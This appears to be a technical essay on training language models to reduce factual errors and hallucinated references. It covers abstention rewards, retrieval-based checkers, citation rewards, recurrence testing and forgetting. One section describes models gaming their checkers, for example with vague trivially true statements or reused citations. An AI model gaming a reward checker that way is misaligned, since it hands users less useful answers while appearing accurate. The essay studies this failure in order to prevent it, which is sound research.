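Suppose a correct answer earns +1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs c. If the model has a chance p of being right, answering earns p − c(1 − p) on average. That is more than 0 only if

p > c / (1 + c)

This is the general form of the earlier thresholds, 50% when c is 1 and 75% when c is 3. If wrong answers carry no penalty, the threshold is 0 and guessing is always the better choice, which is the problem Kalai and colleagues found in benchmarks. A publisher that wants a reference only when the model is at least 90% likely to be right can set c to 9.

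If abstaining earns some other amount, a, the threshold becomes (a + c) / (1 + c).

### TruthRL

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this reward with c = 1 in *TruthRL*. Their training questions have known answers, so the checker only has to compare the model's answer with the accepted one.

The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model answer the same question several times and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Answers that score above the average become more likely. If everything except a correct answer earns −1, an abstention and a wrong answer score the same, and the model learns nothing from comparing them. With the three-valued reward, an abstention scores higher than a wrong answer but lower than a correct one. This reward therefore encourages abstention on questions the model always gets wrong and discourages it on questions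 the model sometimes gets right.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. The models answered either from memory or with retrieved documents in the input. The table gives averages over the four tests, before and after training. The share of abstentions is 100% minus the shares of correct and wrong answers.

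| Model and setting | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, from memory | 32.1% → 31.0% | 53.1% → 20.5% | 14.8% → 48.5% |
| Llama, with documents | 37.7% → 44.4% | 54.1% → 18.8% | 8.2% → 36.8% |
| Qwen, from memory | 22.7% → 18.6% | 61.4% → 12.9% | 15.9% → 68.5% |
| Qwen, with documents | 38.6% → 37.6% | 46.5% → 14.6% | 14.9% → 47.8% |

Wrong answers fell sharply in every row, but correct answers rose in only one. When the models answered from memory, the entire reduction came from abstention. For Llama with documents, extra correct answers account for about a fifth of the reduction, and even those may come from better use of the documents rather than new knowledge. On CRAG alone, the source of the paper's headline figures, the share is about a third. Training also cut wrong answers from 28.6% to 21.0% in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, but barely changed its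 correct answers, which went from 50.7% to 50.9%.

This caution also reduces correct answers. When the researchers gave −1 for abstentions as well as errors, Llama with documents answered 52.2% of questions correctly and 47.7% wrongly. The three-valued reward lowered correct answers by 7.8 percentage points and wrong answers by 28.9. By these figures, the three-valued reward is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about 27% as much harm as a correct one does good.

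The results also support Schulman's view that reinforcement learning is better than SFT at teaching a model when to abstain. The researchers fine-tuned Llama to say "I don't know" to every question it had failed in all 256 attempts. Answering from memory, this model got 19.9% of questions right and 33.5% wrong, worse than TruthRL on both counts. It also abstained on 91.3% of the problems in a school mathematics test, compared with 2.7% for TruthRL. A baseline with ordinary RLHF reduced Llama's wrong answers from 54.1% to 49.6% when it had documents, but raised them from 53.1% to 57.8% when it answered from memory.

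Wei and colleagues then varied the reward for abstaining. The results below are for Llama on CRAG with documents, and the thresholds come from the formula above.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold for answering | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward for abstaining from 0 to 0.5 increased abstentions by 9.7 percentage points, of which 6.1 replaced correct answers and 3.6 replaced wrong ones. About 63% of the answers the model gave up were therefore correct, which is within the range expected from the thresholds of 50% and 75%. When the reward rose from −0.5 to 0, only 13% of the answers given up were correct, below the expected 25% to 50%, so the formula is a rough guide to what training produces.

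### A reward for answers without contradictions

Most requests have no single accepted answer to compare the model's answer with. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) used real chatbot requests and stored up to ten relevant web pages for each. During training, software picks the passages closest to the model's answer, and a checker (Qwen3-32B) looks for contradictions. The answer gets a reward of 1 if the checker finds none and 0 otherwise, even if the only contradiction is one wrong date in a long answer. The researchers call this a binary retrieval-augmented reward.

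They compared it with other training methods on Qwen3-8B, using two tests with long answers and two with short ones:

| Training | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% |
| DPO on automatically checked pairs | 53.4% | 57.2% |
| Reward for overall quality, judged by a model | 65.4% | 58.4% |
| Reward for the share of supported claims | 40.6% | 42.3% |
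| Binary retrieval-augmented reward | 37.5% | 27.6% |

The reward for overall quality increased false claims in long answers, as expected from Lin and colleagues' account of rewards for detail. The binary reward did best on both measures and barely changed the average score on ten tests of general ability, which went from 61.6 to 62.2.

On short questions, the gain was abstention. In PopQA, a set of questions mostly about obscure subjects, wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, and the model abstained on 55.2% of questions. Correct answers fell from about 20% to 18%. When the researchers required an answer to every question, accuracy was 20.2% before training and 20.6% after, so the model had learned almost nothing new. (The abstract describes the result as 44.4% fewer incorrect answers, but that is the difference in percentage points. The relative reduction is 62%.)

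In long answers, the model left out claims instead. Its biographies fell from an average of 30.0 claims to 13.6, while correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. That is a good result for the reader, but other training has removed more correct claims. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded long answers only if documents supported every claim. On one test, their MiMo model fell from about 19.7 correct claims per answer to 14.5. They had removed the KL penalty, which may have made it easier for the model to drop correct claims.

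The KL penalty matters a great deal in Chen and colleagues' method, because abstaining earns 1, the same as a correct answer. By the formula above, the threshold for answering is then 100%, so reward alone would give a model no reason to answer. With the penalty, the formula for the end point of RLHF multiplies the probabilities of right answers and abstentions by the same factor, so their ratio stays fixed while wrong answers almost disappear. The model with the sporadic error would go from 30% right answers and 10% abstentions to 75% and 25%. The model with the missing fact would go from 0.1% and 10% to 1% and 99%. A model can therefore end up abstaining mainly where it lacks the fact, provided that it already abstains sometimes.

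This reward is poor at detecting invented references. Web pages that credit the line about the map to Korzybski contradict the claim that Russell wrote it. But hardly any page states that an invented article doesn't exist, so an answer that named Korzybski and cited a fabricated article could earn the full reward. A checker that requires support for every claim would catch the fabricated article, but it would also reject true claims that the stored documents don't mention.

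Wang and colleagues' results also suggest that models learn caution faster than facts. On TriviaQA, MiMo's wrong answers fell quickly in the first 40 training steps, and its correct answers rose mostly after that. Correct answers rose from 36.5% to 45.9% by the end, but the training included other TriviaQA questions. On SimpleQA, correct answers rose only from 1.9% to 2.2%, while wrong answers fell from 51.1% to 14.2%.

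The caution can also depend on the prompt. In a separate experiment, half of the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the researchers left this instruction out of the test, the model correctly declined none of the unanswerable questions. A user whose prompt lacks the instruction may therefore still get guesses.

Adding knowledge seems to require training on the facts themselves. In *PretrainRL*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) did this by continuing to pretrain base models, combining ordinary next-word training on true statements with DPO pairs that set each true answer against false ones to which the model gave high probability. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on PopQA rose from 13.1% to 37.7%. DPO alone lowered it to 9.7%, which fits the earlier warning that DPO can make a wrong answer less likely without making the right one more likely. Liu and colleagues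 argue that models are harder to teach new facts after post-training, which is when most corrections are made.

### Why training for reasoning can increase errors

Developers also use reinforcement learning to make models work through a problem in writing before they answer. The reward often depends only on the final answer. Li and Ng (2025), in *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*, argue that this increases hallucination. They compared DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, with DeepSeek-V3. R1 gave truthful answers to 45.2% of TruthfulQA questions, and V3 to 53.0%. On HaluEval-QA, which asks a model to pick out the correct answer, R1 scored 51.8% and V3 scored 70.6%.

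The paper's evidence is less uniform than its title suggests. Four of the six pairs in its first comparison involve models trained by SFT to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so those pairs provide little evidence about reinforcement learning itself. In the main results, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 also scored higher than GPT-4o on all three hallucination tests.

TruthRL's experiments offer a cleaner comparison because they test the same model before and after training. When Llama was trained with a reward of −1 for everything except a correct answer, its correct answers from memory rose from 32.1% to 36.7%, but its wrong ones rose from 53.1% to 63.3%, because it stopped abstaining. This reward makes guessing better than abstaining whenever there is any chance of being right, so explaining the extra wrong answers requires no special theory of reasoning.

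Li and Ng propose three other causes. First, when correct answers are rare, most attempts receive no reward, and an occasional success produces a large, erratic update. If the chance of success is p, the variance of the update divided by the square of its average is (1 − p)/p, which is 1 at 50% and 99 at 1%. Second, the model has to keep trying varied answers to find a correct one, and many of these are false. Third, a model that always gives the same wrong answer never receives a reward, so nothing pushes it towards another answer. These causes explain why training may fail to remove an error, but they explain less well why errors become more common. The second and third also conflict over whether the model's answers vary too much or too little.

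They also examined 200 questions that DeepSeek-V3 had answered correctly and R1 had not, and traced most of the errors to false steps in the reasoning. In their proposed fix, factuality-aware step-wise policy optimization (FSPO), a checker compares each sentence of the reasoning with Wikipedia passages. A sentence scores +1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 otherwise. FSPO adds the average score to the reward for the final answer. Normally, training makes every token in an above-average answer more likely. FSPO instead makes contradicted sentences in those answers less likely, and makes supported sentences more likely even in below-average answers.

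The researchers trained models on 2,000 factual questions and 8,000 mathematics problems. For the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, scores rose from 38.2% to 58.4% on TruthfulQA and from 48.0% to 83.0% on HaluEval-QA. FSPO also did better on HaluEval-QA than ordinary GRPO trained on the same data, so the step-wise checks contributed. But HaluEval-QA tests whether a model can recognise a correct answer, not whether it writes one, and TruthfulQA counts evasive replies as truthful, so the results don't show whether the model learned more facts or became more cautious.

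KnowRL, Ren and colleagues' method, benefited much less from checking the reasoning. If the final answer is wrong, the model loses 1 point but can earn up to 1 point back for supported facts in its reasoning. The full method, which begins with SFT, raised the 7-billion-parameter model's TruthfulQA score from 33.1% to 38.2%. Without the reward for supported facts, the score was 37.8%. On SimpleQA, the model scored 4.6% with that reward and 4.0% without it. Most of the improvement therefore came from other parts of the method, mainly the SFT.

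In Wang and colleagues' experiments, checking the reasoning improved answers based on a supplied text but made answers on an open-domain test less accurate. They suspect that the checker treated tentative steps as false claims, even though the model later corrected them. These methods also need documents that cover the question, which *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) identifies as a limitation.

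### Rewards for citations

A checker can also test whether a source supports the sentence that cites it, a judgement that WebGPT and GopherCite left to people. *DR Tulu* (2025), a project that trains models to write research reports, uses the reward

reward = 0.6 × F + 0.4 × V

V is the share of citations that lead to a passage the model retrieved. F is the average claim score, based on a language model's judgement of how well the cited passages support each claim. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses the same weights and includes the judge's instructions. A claim counts as partially supported if more than half of its content matches the passage, even if a small part contradicts it.

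The map example shows how this reward would treat a misattribution. Suppose the model has retrieved a passage stating that Korzybski wrote the line in *Science and Sanity* in 1933. The third row is based on the assumption that partial support gives F a value of two thirds.

| Sentence and citation | F | V | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names Korzybski and cites the passage | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Names Russell and cites the passage; judge finds no support | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
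| Names Russell but has the right book, year and quotation; judge finds partial support | 0.67 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Cites an invented source | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reward catches the invented source completely. A real source that doesn't support the claim still earns 0.4, and a sentence with only the name wrong could earn 0.8. In a report with ten claims, one completely unsupported claim lowers the reward only from 1 to 0.94. Multiplying F by V instead of adding them would give an unsupported claim nothing, and the judge could be told to count any wrong name as no support. Neither change would help if the retrieved page itself credits Russell.

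*ATTRICITE* (2026) gives a small model a passage from a published paper with the citation removed. The model searches for papers and must choose one it has retrieved, so it can't invent one. The reward is 1 if its choice matches the original citation and 0 otherwise. This trains the model to find a likely source but doesn't check whether the source supports the claim. A good answer can also score 0. In an example from *CiteGuard* (2025), the published text cited a 1988 paper for a method called behavioural cloning, and the system suggested a 2001 paper instead. Human annotators judged both relevant, but a reward for matching the original citation would count only the 1988 paper as correct.

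*FineRef* (2026) trains a model to correct its own citation errors. The model writes an answer, names the type of each citation error and then revises the answer. It earns rewards for naming the errors correctly, for the quality of both versions and for the improvement between them. The reward for the first version matters because rewarding improvement alone would encourage poor first drafts.

### How the checker's mistakes change the model

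A checker can pass a wrong answer or reject a right one. Suppose it passes a share f of wrong answers and rejects a share g of right ones, and the reward is +1 for a pass, −1 for a rejection and 0 for abstaining. If f and g add up to less than 1, answering pays only if

p > (1 − 2f) / (2 − 2f − 2g)

With a perfect checker, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above a threshold of 50%. If the checker passes half of all wrong answers but makes no other mistakes, the threshold falls to 0 and the model should always guess. If it instead rejects half of all right answers, the threshold rises to 100% and the model should never answer.

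Something close to the last case happened when Wei and colleagues replaced their language-model checker with a simple rule. Llama then abstained on 96.4% of questions and got the rest wrong, probably because a rule that compares wording can reject a correct answer that uses a different form of a name.

Models can also satisfy a checker without becoming more useful. In Chen and colleagues' tests, rewarding the share of supported claims led the model towards vague, trivially true statements. The model's score on AlpacaEval, which has a language model judge overall quality, fell from 54.7 to 42.2. Rewarding the share of uncontradicted claims produced true statements that were less relevant to the request. Even the binary reward led to very short, uninformative answers when the KL penalty was too weak.

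Rewarding length is a poor remedy. When Wang and colleagues rewarded the model for the number of claims, it wrote more of them but became less accurate. A model rewarded for citations can also raise its score by attaching the same few sources to many statements. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) describes a system for writing peer reviews that penalises more than 3.5 citations per source.

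The choice of checker also affects the results. Wang and colleagues got worse results with a Gemini Flash model than with GPT-OSS-120B, which sometimes hallucinated but was stricter. Wei and colleagues had three models grade their final answers and got similar error rates, from 18.2% to 20.2%. TruthRL therefore probably didn't just exploit one judge's quirks, though the three judges could still share some mistakes.

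Correction records are useful for auditing a checker before training. Auditors can make four test answers from record 0417: the original, the corrected one, one with only the wrong author, and one with only the invented article. The checker should pass only the corrected answer. Auditors should count the checker's mistakes on misattributions and fabrications separately, because a checker that looks for contradictions could catch most wrong authors and still pass nearly every invented article. They should also repeat the audit during training with answers the model has just written, since the records contain only errors the model made before it had a checker to exploit.

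## Does a corrected error stay corrected?

Once a model has trained on record 0417, a developer can ask it about the map again and see whether it names Korzybski. One right answer proves little. The model may have learned only that exact prompt, it may have been lucky, or it may lose the correction in the next round of training. Four tests separate these cases:

| Test | Example |
|---|---|
| The same question again | Who wrote that the map is not the territory? Give a source. |
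| Other words or another language | Whose line is it that the map is not the territory? Von wem stammt der Satz, die Karte sei nicht das Gebiet? |
| Related facts | Which book of 1933 contains Korzybski's remark about maps? |
| After later training | All of these questions, for every later version of the model and for its successor |

### Measuring the recurrence rate

For each question in the held-back test set, the developer asks the model many times in new chats and sorts the answers into right, abstained, wrong in the old way, and wrong in a new way. The recurrence rate is the share that are wrong in the old way. The developer should report it with the other three shares, because the rate is also zero for a model that always abstains or one that has switched from one wrong answer, Russell, to another, Whitehead.

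A rate of zero in the test doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no recurrence in n independent attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

A model that avoids the old error in 100 attempts could still repeat it about 3% of the time. If a million people asked the question, up to 30,000 could get the old error. Ruling out a rate above 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 attempts without the error, and ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes 2,995.

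The attempts also have to be independent. If the software always picks the most probable next piece of text, 100 attempts produce essentially the same answer 100 times and count as one. A similar problem arises when a developer pools many records. With N records and m attempts on each, the pooled attempts are worth only about

N × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between attempts on the same record. For 100 records, 20 attempts each and a ρ of 0.5, the 2,000 attempts are worth about 190. To estimate an average recurrence rate, it is therefore better to test more records than to ask about each one more often.

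The developer also needs a comparison group, because the old error may become rarer for reasons unrelated to the correction. One solution is to leave a random half of the records out of training. Suppose the old error appears in 40% of attempts in both halves before training, and afterwards in 5% for the trained records and 28% for the others. The whole fall for the trained records is 35 points, but 12 of those points also occurred without training on the record. The specific corrections account for the remaining 23. (The starting rate has to come from fresh attempts. The attempt that the reviewer flagged was wrong by definition.)

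### The same fact in a different question

SFT does well on the first test, at least right after training. Gekhman and colleagues' model eventually reproduced every answer it had trained on, and the model in Kaplan and colleagues' main experiment learned 94.6% of the new facts. RLHF can leave more of the error in place than SFT does, as in the earlier worked example, especially when the model lacks the fact.

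Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on the next two tests in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions and answers made from Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which happened after the model's original training data ended. They then tested it on other questions. Some were directly about the facts. Others were indirect, such as which countries needed international humanitarian aid in 2025, which the model could answer only by using what it had learned about particular disasters.

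The researchers compared ordinary SFT with self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), in which one model plays two roles. The "teacher" receives the question together with the correct answer. The "student" receives only the question and writes its own answer. Training then reduces

loss(θ) = KL( π_θ(·|x) ‖ π(·|x, c) )

where x is the question, c is the correct answer, π_θ is the student and π is the teacher. KL is the same measure of distance between probabilities that the KL penalty uses. (In practice the researchers got better results with the two distributions the other way round.)

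For record 0417, the student might begin its answer with "Bertrand". The teacher has the corrected answer in its input, so it gives "Alfred" a much higher probability at that point, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Because training compares the two models on every possible next token, the student can learn "Alfred" without ever having written it, unlike a model in ordinary reinforcement learning.

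| Training | Direct questions, every detail right | Direct questions, some correct information and nothing false | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Next-word training on the articles | 9% | 37% | 7% |
| SFT on questions and answers | 80% | 95% | 80% |
| SDFT | 89% | 100% | 98% |

Training on text that contains the right fact worked badly, so a developer shouldn't expect a model to learn a correction just because the right answer appears in a few new documents. Shenfeld and colleagues conclude that SFT teaches a model to reproduce specific answers without properly absorbing the facts. That seems too strong, since their SFT model answered 80% of the indirect questions correctly, which a model that could only recite would not do. SDFT still did clearly better on those questions.

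SDFT also has drawbacks. It took about 2.5 times as much computation and four times as much time as SFT. It depends on the model making good use of the answer in its input, and the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen did worse on science questions with SDFT than with SFT. The student can also pick up phrases that make sense only for the teacher, such as "Based on the text...", even though the student is given no text.

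Neither result covers questions asked in another language. A model that names Korzybski in English could still name Russell in German, so the developer has to test that separately.

### Does correcting some facts improve others?

A correction is more useful if it also makes the model more accurate on questions that nobody has checked. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Memory Alignment*, tested how far this happens. They built FactualBench, a set of 181,176 short Chinese questions from an online encyclopedia, and took the test questions from different entries than the training questions. For each training question, the model wrote eight answers with more randomness than usual. A checker compared each answer with the accepted one, and the researchers used DPO to train the model to prefer its own right answers to its wrong ones.

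They also retrained the same model, Qwen2-7B, with FLAME (Lin and colleagues) and FactTune (Tian and colleagues), two earlier methods that use long, open-ended answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on five factual tests.

| Test | Before | FLAME | FactTune | Self-memory alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactualBench | 56.3 | 55.2 | 56.2 | 58.8 |
| TruthfulQA | 52.8 | 50.4 | 54.5 | 54.5 |
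| HalluQA | 46.4 | 50.0 | 50.4 | 49.8 |
| CMMLU | 80.9 | 80.1 | 80.1 | 82.2 |
| HaluEval | 52.3 | 51.7 | 50.8 | 54.0 |

Self-memory alignment improved all five scores, while FLAME lowered four and FactTune three. The gains were small, between 1 and 4 points, but a second model, Baichuan1, rose from 48.2% to 57.4% on FactualBench. Abstention can't explain the gains on FactualBench, because it counts "I don't know" as wrong. TruthfulQA and HaluEval were originally English tests, so some of the improvement may also carry over between languages, though only in general accuracy.

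The training most likely made the models better at producing facts they had already learned. Before the training, Baichuan1 could answer many more questions in eight attempts than in one, which fits the sporadic errors described earlier.

One of the study's side experiments suggests that training on correction records can make a model less accurate. The obvious preference pair sets a verified answer against the model's own wrong one. When Zhang and colleagues trained Baichuan1 on pairs like this, with GPT-4's reference answers as the preferred ones, its accuracy on FactualBench fell from 48.2% to 5.4%. When Baichuan1 wrote the preferred answers itself, using the encyclopedia text, accuracy still fell to 18.2%. When GPT-4 wrote both answers in each pair, accuracy was 49.1%.

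The two answers in a pair therefore need to come from the same source. If only the rejected answers are in the model's own style, DPO can lower its loss by moving the model away from that style, regardless of the facts. For record 0417, a safer method is to sample several answers from the model and use the verified answer only to sort right from wrong. This works only if the model sometimes names Korzybski.

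Other studies also find that factual training carries over to new domains, with some loss. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) reports that models trained to be more factual in one domain became more factual in others, though training data from the same domain worked better. The models also gave less detailed answers and abstained more often. Removing random claims from the training answers helped too, though less than removing doubtful ones, so part of the benefit came from the models saying less. *Mask-DPO*, the method that trains on individual sentences, raised a Llama model's factual score on biographies from 30.3% to 39.4% without any training on biographies.

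For closed-domain errors, whether a correction carries over to new tasks can depend on which part of the system the training changes. In *Teaching Language Models to Hallucinate Less with Synthetic Tasks*, Jones, Palangi and colleagues (2023) trained two models to pick names from a list without inventing any, then tested them on search results, meeting transcripts and medical conversations. They trained either all of a model's weights or only a learned addition to its system message, the standing instructions it receives with each prompt. In both cases, they also trained on ordinary prompts to keep the model's other answers stable. Orca's average hallucination rate fell from 25.8% to 18.3% with the new system message, but rose to 31.5% when they trained all the weights. Both approaches lowered Vicuna's rate slightly.

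Preference training in general can also lose its benefits outside the training domain. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, found that having a model label examples from the new domain reduced this loss considerably but made answers less varied. They tested summarization, helpfulness and safety, so the result applies to factual corrections only by analogy.

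### Negative flips

None of these studies follows individual human corrections of facts through successive rounds of RLHF. The studies of forgetting come closer, but they measure average scores on whole tests, so we can't tell from them how likely the Korzybski correction is to survive the next three updates.

Average accuracy can also rise while individual corrections are lost. A negative flip is a question that the old version answered correctly and the new version gets wrong. If 10% of questions flip from right to wrong and 14% from wrong to right, accuracy rises by 4 points, but users who relied on the answers to the first group now get wrong ones. Software developers guard against this with regression tests, a fixed set of checks they run on every new version. Model developers can build similar tests from correction records and refuse to release a version that brings back a serious error.

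Chance can produce apparent flips. Suppose both versions answer every question correctly 90% of the time. With one attempt per question, about 9% of questions will look like negative flips (0.9 × 0.1). Asking each question several times reduces this problem, and comparing two runs of the old version shows how many flips to expect from chance alone.

The 15-point fall that Kaplan and colleagues measured after SFT on new facts is close to a count of negative flips, because the test included only facts the model already knew well. Their experiments with invented place names also help predict which facts are at risk. After the model learned 10,000 invented facts, its accuracy on real places fell more when the invented names looked more real: 2.1 points for random codes, 3.8 and 7.2 for two mixtures of code and name, and 10.3 for real-looking names. With a million real-looking names, accuracy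 fell by 39 points.

They explain this with a simplified model of memory, in which the probability of forgetting a fact is roughly

Pr(forget) ≈ g( m / (η × √(S/d)) )

Here g falls as its input rises. The margin, m, is how far the right answer's score was ahead of its closest rival's before the new training. S is the sum of the squared overlaps between the fact's subject and the subjects of the new facts, η is the learning rate (the size of each training step), and d is the number of dimensions in the model's internal representations. The researchers present this as a guide to which facts are more vulnerable, not as a way to calculate exact rates.

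If the formula is right, a correction that makes Korzybski only slightly more likely than Russell is easier to lose than one with a wide margin, even if both pass a single test today. The formula also suggests that a regression test should cover previously correct answers about subjects similar to the corrected ones, such as famous lines by other twentieth-century thinkers.

### Why reinforcement learning may forget less

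*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compares how much models forget under SFT and reinforcement learning. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or software tool use, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. The reinforcement learning used GRPO with a reward for success and no KL penalty. Settings such as the learning rate affect both learning and forgetting, so the researchers trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach. As the model improved at the new task, its scores on the unrelated benchmarks hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell with SFT, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

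The proposed explanation is that many different sets of probabilities solve a new task equally well, and reinforcement learning tends to reach one close to the model's original probabilities because it trains on answers the model already writes. SFT pulls the model towards the answers in its training data, even ones the model was unlikely to write.

Suppose the model names Korzybski in 30% of its answers to the map question, in various wordings. The reviewer's exact wording is one of these and makes up 1% of all answers. If the reward is 1 for any right answer and 0 otherwise, the closest model to the original that always earns the reward keeps all the right answers in their old proportions and drops the rest. Its KL divergence from the original is log(1/0.30), or 1.2. If SFT teaches the model to give only the reviewer's wording, the model also always names the right author, but the divergence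 is log(1/0.01), or 4.6, which is almost four times as large.

The paper proves that, under certain conditions and with this kind of reward, reinforcement learning converges on the closest solution that the model can represent. It also tests whether distance predicts forgetting. In a small image classifier, the KL divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). For the language models the figure was 71%. (These figures measure the divergence from the old model to the new one. The calculation above uses the other direction, which predicted forgetting in the classifier almost as well.)

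In the classifier, the researchers also worked out which training labels would solve the task while changing the model least. SFT on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Reinforcement learning's advantage therefore seems to come from the answers the model trains on, not from reinforcement learning as such. A comparison of four methods supports this. The two that trained on the model's own current answers caused little forgetting, whether or not they also penalized wrong answers.

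In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Removing the KL penalty from reinforcement learning made little difference to forgetting in most of their comparisons. SFT on answers the model had written before training still caused forgetting, but collecting new answers from the model at the start of each pass through the data reduced it substantially. Collecting new answers on each pass is useful for corrections because it takes much less compute than full reinforcement learning. A developer can sample answers, train on those that match the verified ones, and then sample again.

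Their simulation also suggests that the advantage has limits. They represented a model's existing knowledge and a new task as two bell curves. When the simulated model was a single curve that had to cover both, reinforcement learning lost slightly more of the old knowledge than SFT did (overlap fell by 0.70, compared with 0.64). When the model had a separate curve for the new task, overlap fell by 0.12 with SFT and hardly at all with reinforcement learning. The researchers argue that real language models are more like the second case.

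There is reason to be careful in applying these results to factual corrections, because even the closest solution to a missing fact is far from the original model. If the model names Korzybski in only 0.1% of its answers, the smallest possible move is log(1/0.001), or 6.9. If forgetting depends on distance, adding a missing fact is risky under any method.

Both studies also based rewards on automatic checks for success, whereas RLHF rewards what reviewers prefer. InstructGPT lost accuracy on two reading tests during RLHF. *RL's Razor* leaves open why a larger shift causes more forgetting and whether the pattern holds for the largest models.

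### Does self-distillation protect earlier training?

SDFT also trains on the model's own answers, so the model should forget less than it would with SFT. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this by training one model on tool use, science and medical questions in turn. With SDFT, the model improved on each new skill and kept the earlier ones, whereas with SFT its performance on each skill fell once training on the next began. The researchers say SDFT still causes some loss of earlier abilities.

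In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) got much worse results with a related method, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), in which the teacher receives feedback on the student's answer. They compared SDPO with GRPO by training a model on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn. At first SDPO learned faster, reaching 56.4% in mathematics against 44.7% for GRPO. By the end of the sequence, its mathematics score had fallen to 34.4%, close to the 32.7% the model scored before any training. Its tool use score was 9.9%, down from 48.9% before training. The model trained with GRPO finished above the starting model in every category.

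How the teacher changes during training seems to matter a great deal. In the versions above, the teacher stayed fixed. When the researchers instead moved it 5% of the way towards the student at every step, the model's scores collapsed after the third task and stayed near zero. This is likely because the teacher and student copy each other's mistakes, and a signal on every token repeats them many times. In training on mathematics alone, updating the teacher only every few steps raised the average score from 65.3% to 71.8%.

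The two papers' findings may be compatible, because Shenfeld and colleagues compared self-distillation mainly with forms of SFT, while Wang and colleagues compared it with reinforcement learning. Self-distillation could cause less forgetting than SFT but more than reinforcement learning. That doesn't explain the collapse, which suggests that self-distillation needs careful settings. A developer who uses it to add missing facts should run the full regression test after every round.

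### Can later training undo a correction?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that post-training is inherently fragile. They call a model's tendency to return to its pretraining behaviour "elasticity", and compare it to two springs joined end to end. When something pulls on both, the weaker spring stretches more. The huge pretraining dataset corresponds to the stiff spring, and the small post-training dataset to the weak one.

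Their theorem treats a model as a program that compresses text, since a model that predicts a text well can also store it in less space. It considers a large dataset D₁, a smaller one D₂, and a still smaller third dataset that disturbs the model. As the third grows, the model gets worse at compressing both of the others, but D₂ suffers more by a factor of about

k = |D₁| / |D₂|

If the pretraining data is 10,000 times as large as the post-training data, the post-training behaviour deteriorates roughly 10,000 times as fast as the pretraining behaviour. Ji and colleagues report that further fine-tuning in their experiments quickly weakened what post-training had taught, and that the decline slowed once a model was close to its pretraining behaviour. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data.

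The theorem is weaker evidence than the experiments because it assumes that the model trains on all three datasets together. This leaves out the order of training, and in practice the most recent training often has the most influence. The research also studied behaviour such as refusing harmful requests, and training may affect a single fact differently.

Later experiments suggest that the kind of further training matters. Chen and colleagues measured forgetting on unrelated tests, including two of safety, which fine-tuning often weakens. On average, SFT caused clear losses on these tests and reinforcement learning caused no noticeable ones. GRPO also preserved earlier abilities through all four stages of Wang and colleagues' sequence. These results show that ordinary reinforcement learning need not undo earlier training, but they don't refute elasticity, because neither experiment tried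 to push a model back to its old behaviour.

If elasticity applies to facts, its effect on a correction would depend on the pretraining text. A model that returned to its pretraining behaviour would again make the error occasionally if most of that text names Korzybski, or systematically if most of it credits Russell. Corrections of popular misattributions would then be the most likely to fail, and a developer could reduce the risk by including them again in each later round of training.

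### What carries over to a new base model

When developers replace a base model, a correction stored in the old model's weights doesn't move to the new one. The new model starts from its own pretraining. It may already have learned that Korzybski wrote the line, or it may repeat the mistake for the same reasons the old model made it.

The records carry over best, because the evidence about Korzybski's book doesn't depend on any model. The diagnosis does depend on the model, so the developer has to check again whether the new one has learned each fact. Old preference pairs need similar care. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2 on pairs of answers written by Baichuan1, and its accuracy on FactualBench rose to 58.2%, close to the 58.8% it reached when trained on its own answers. But in a separate test of helpfulness, its answers beat those it gave before this training only 39% of the time, compared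 with 58% when it had trained on its own answers.

A reward model can also score a new model's answers, since it needs only their text. However, it was trained on the old model's mistakes and may miss new kinds, so reviewers should compare its scores with their own judgements before training begins. The test questions can be reused if they haven't leaked into the new pretraining data. Running them before training lets the developer train only on the errors the new model still makes and keep the other records as regression tests.

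## When is a correction better kept outside the model's weights?

Most organisations that use a language model can't retrain it. A newspaper that rents access to a model can still stop a known error, because it controls the model's input and what readers see of its output. It can correct a document that the model retrieves, insert a stored correction into the prompt, check references before displaying them, or block certain words. A developer with access to the weights can also use knowledge editing, which changes a single fact without an ordinary training run.

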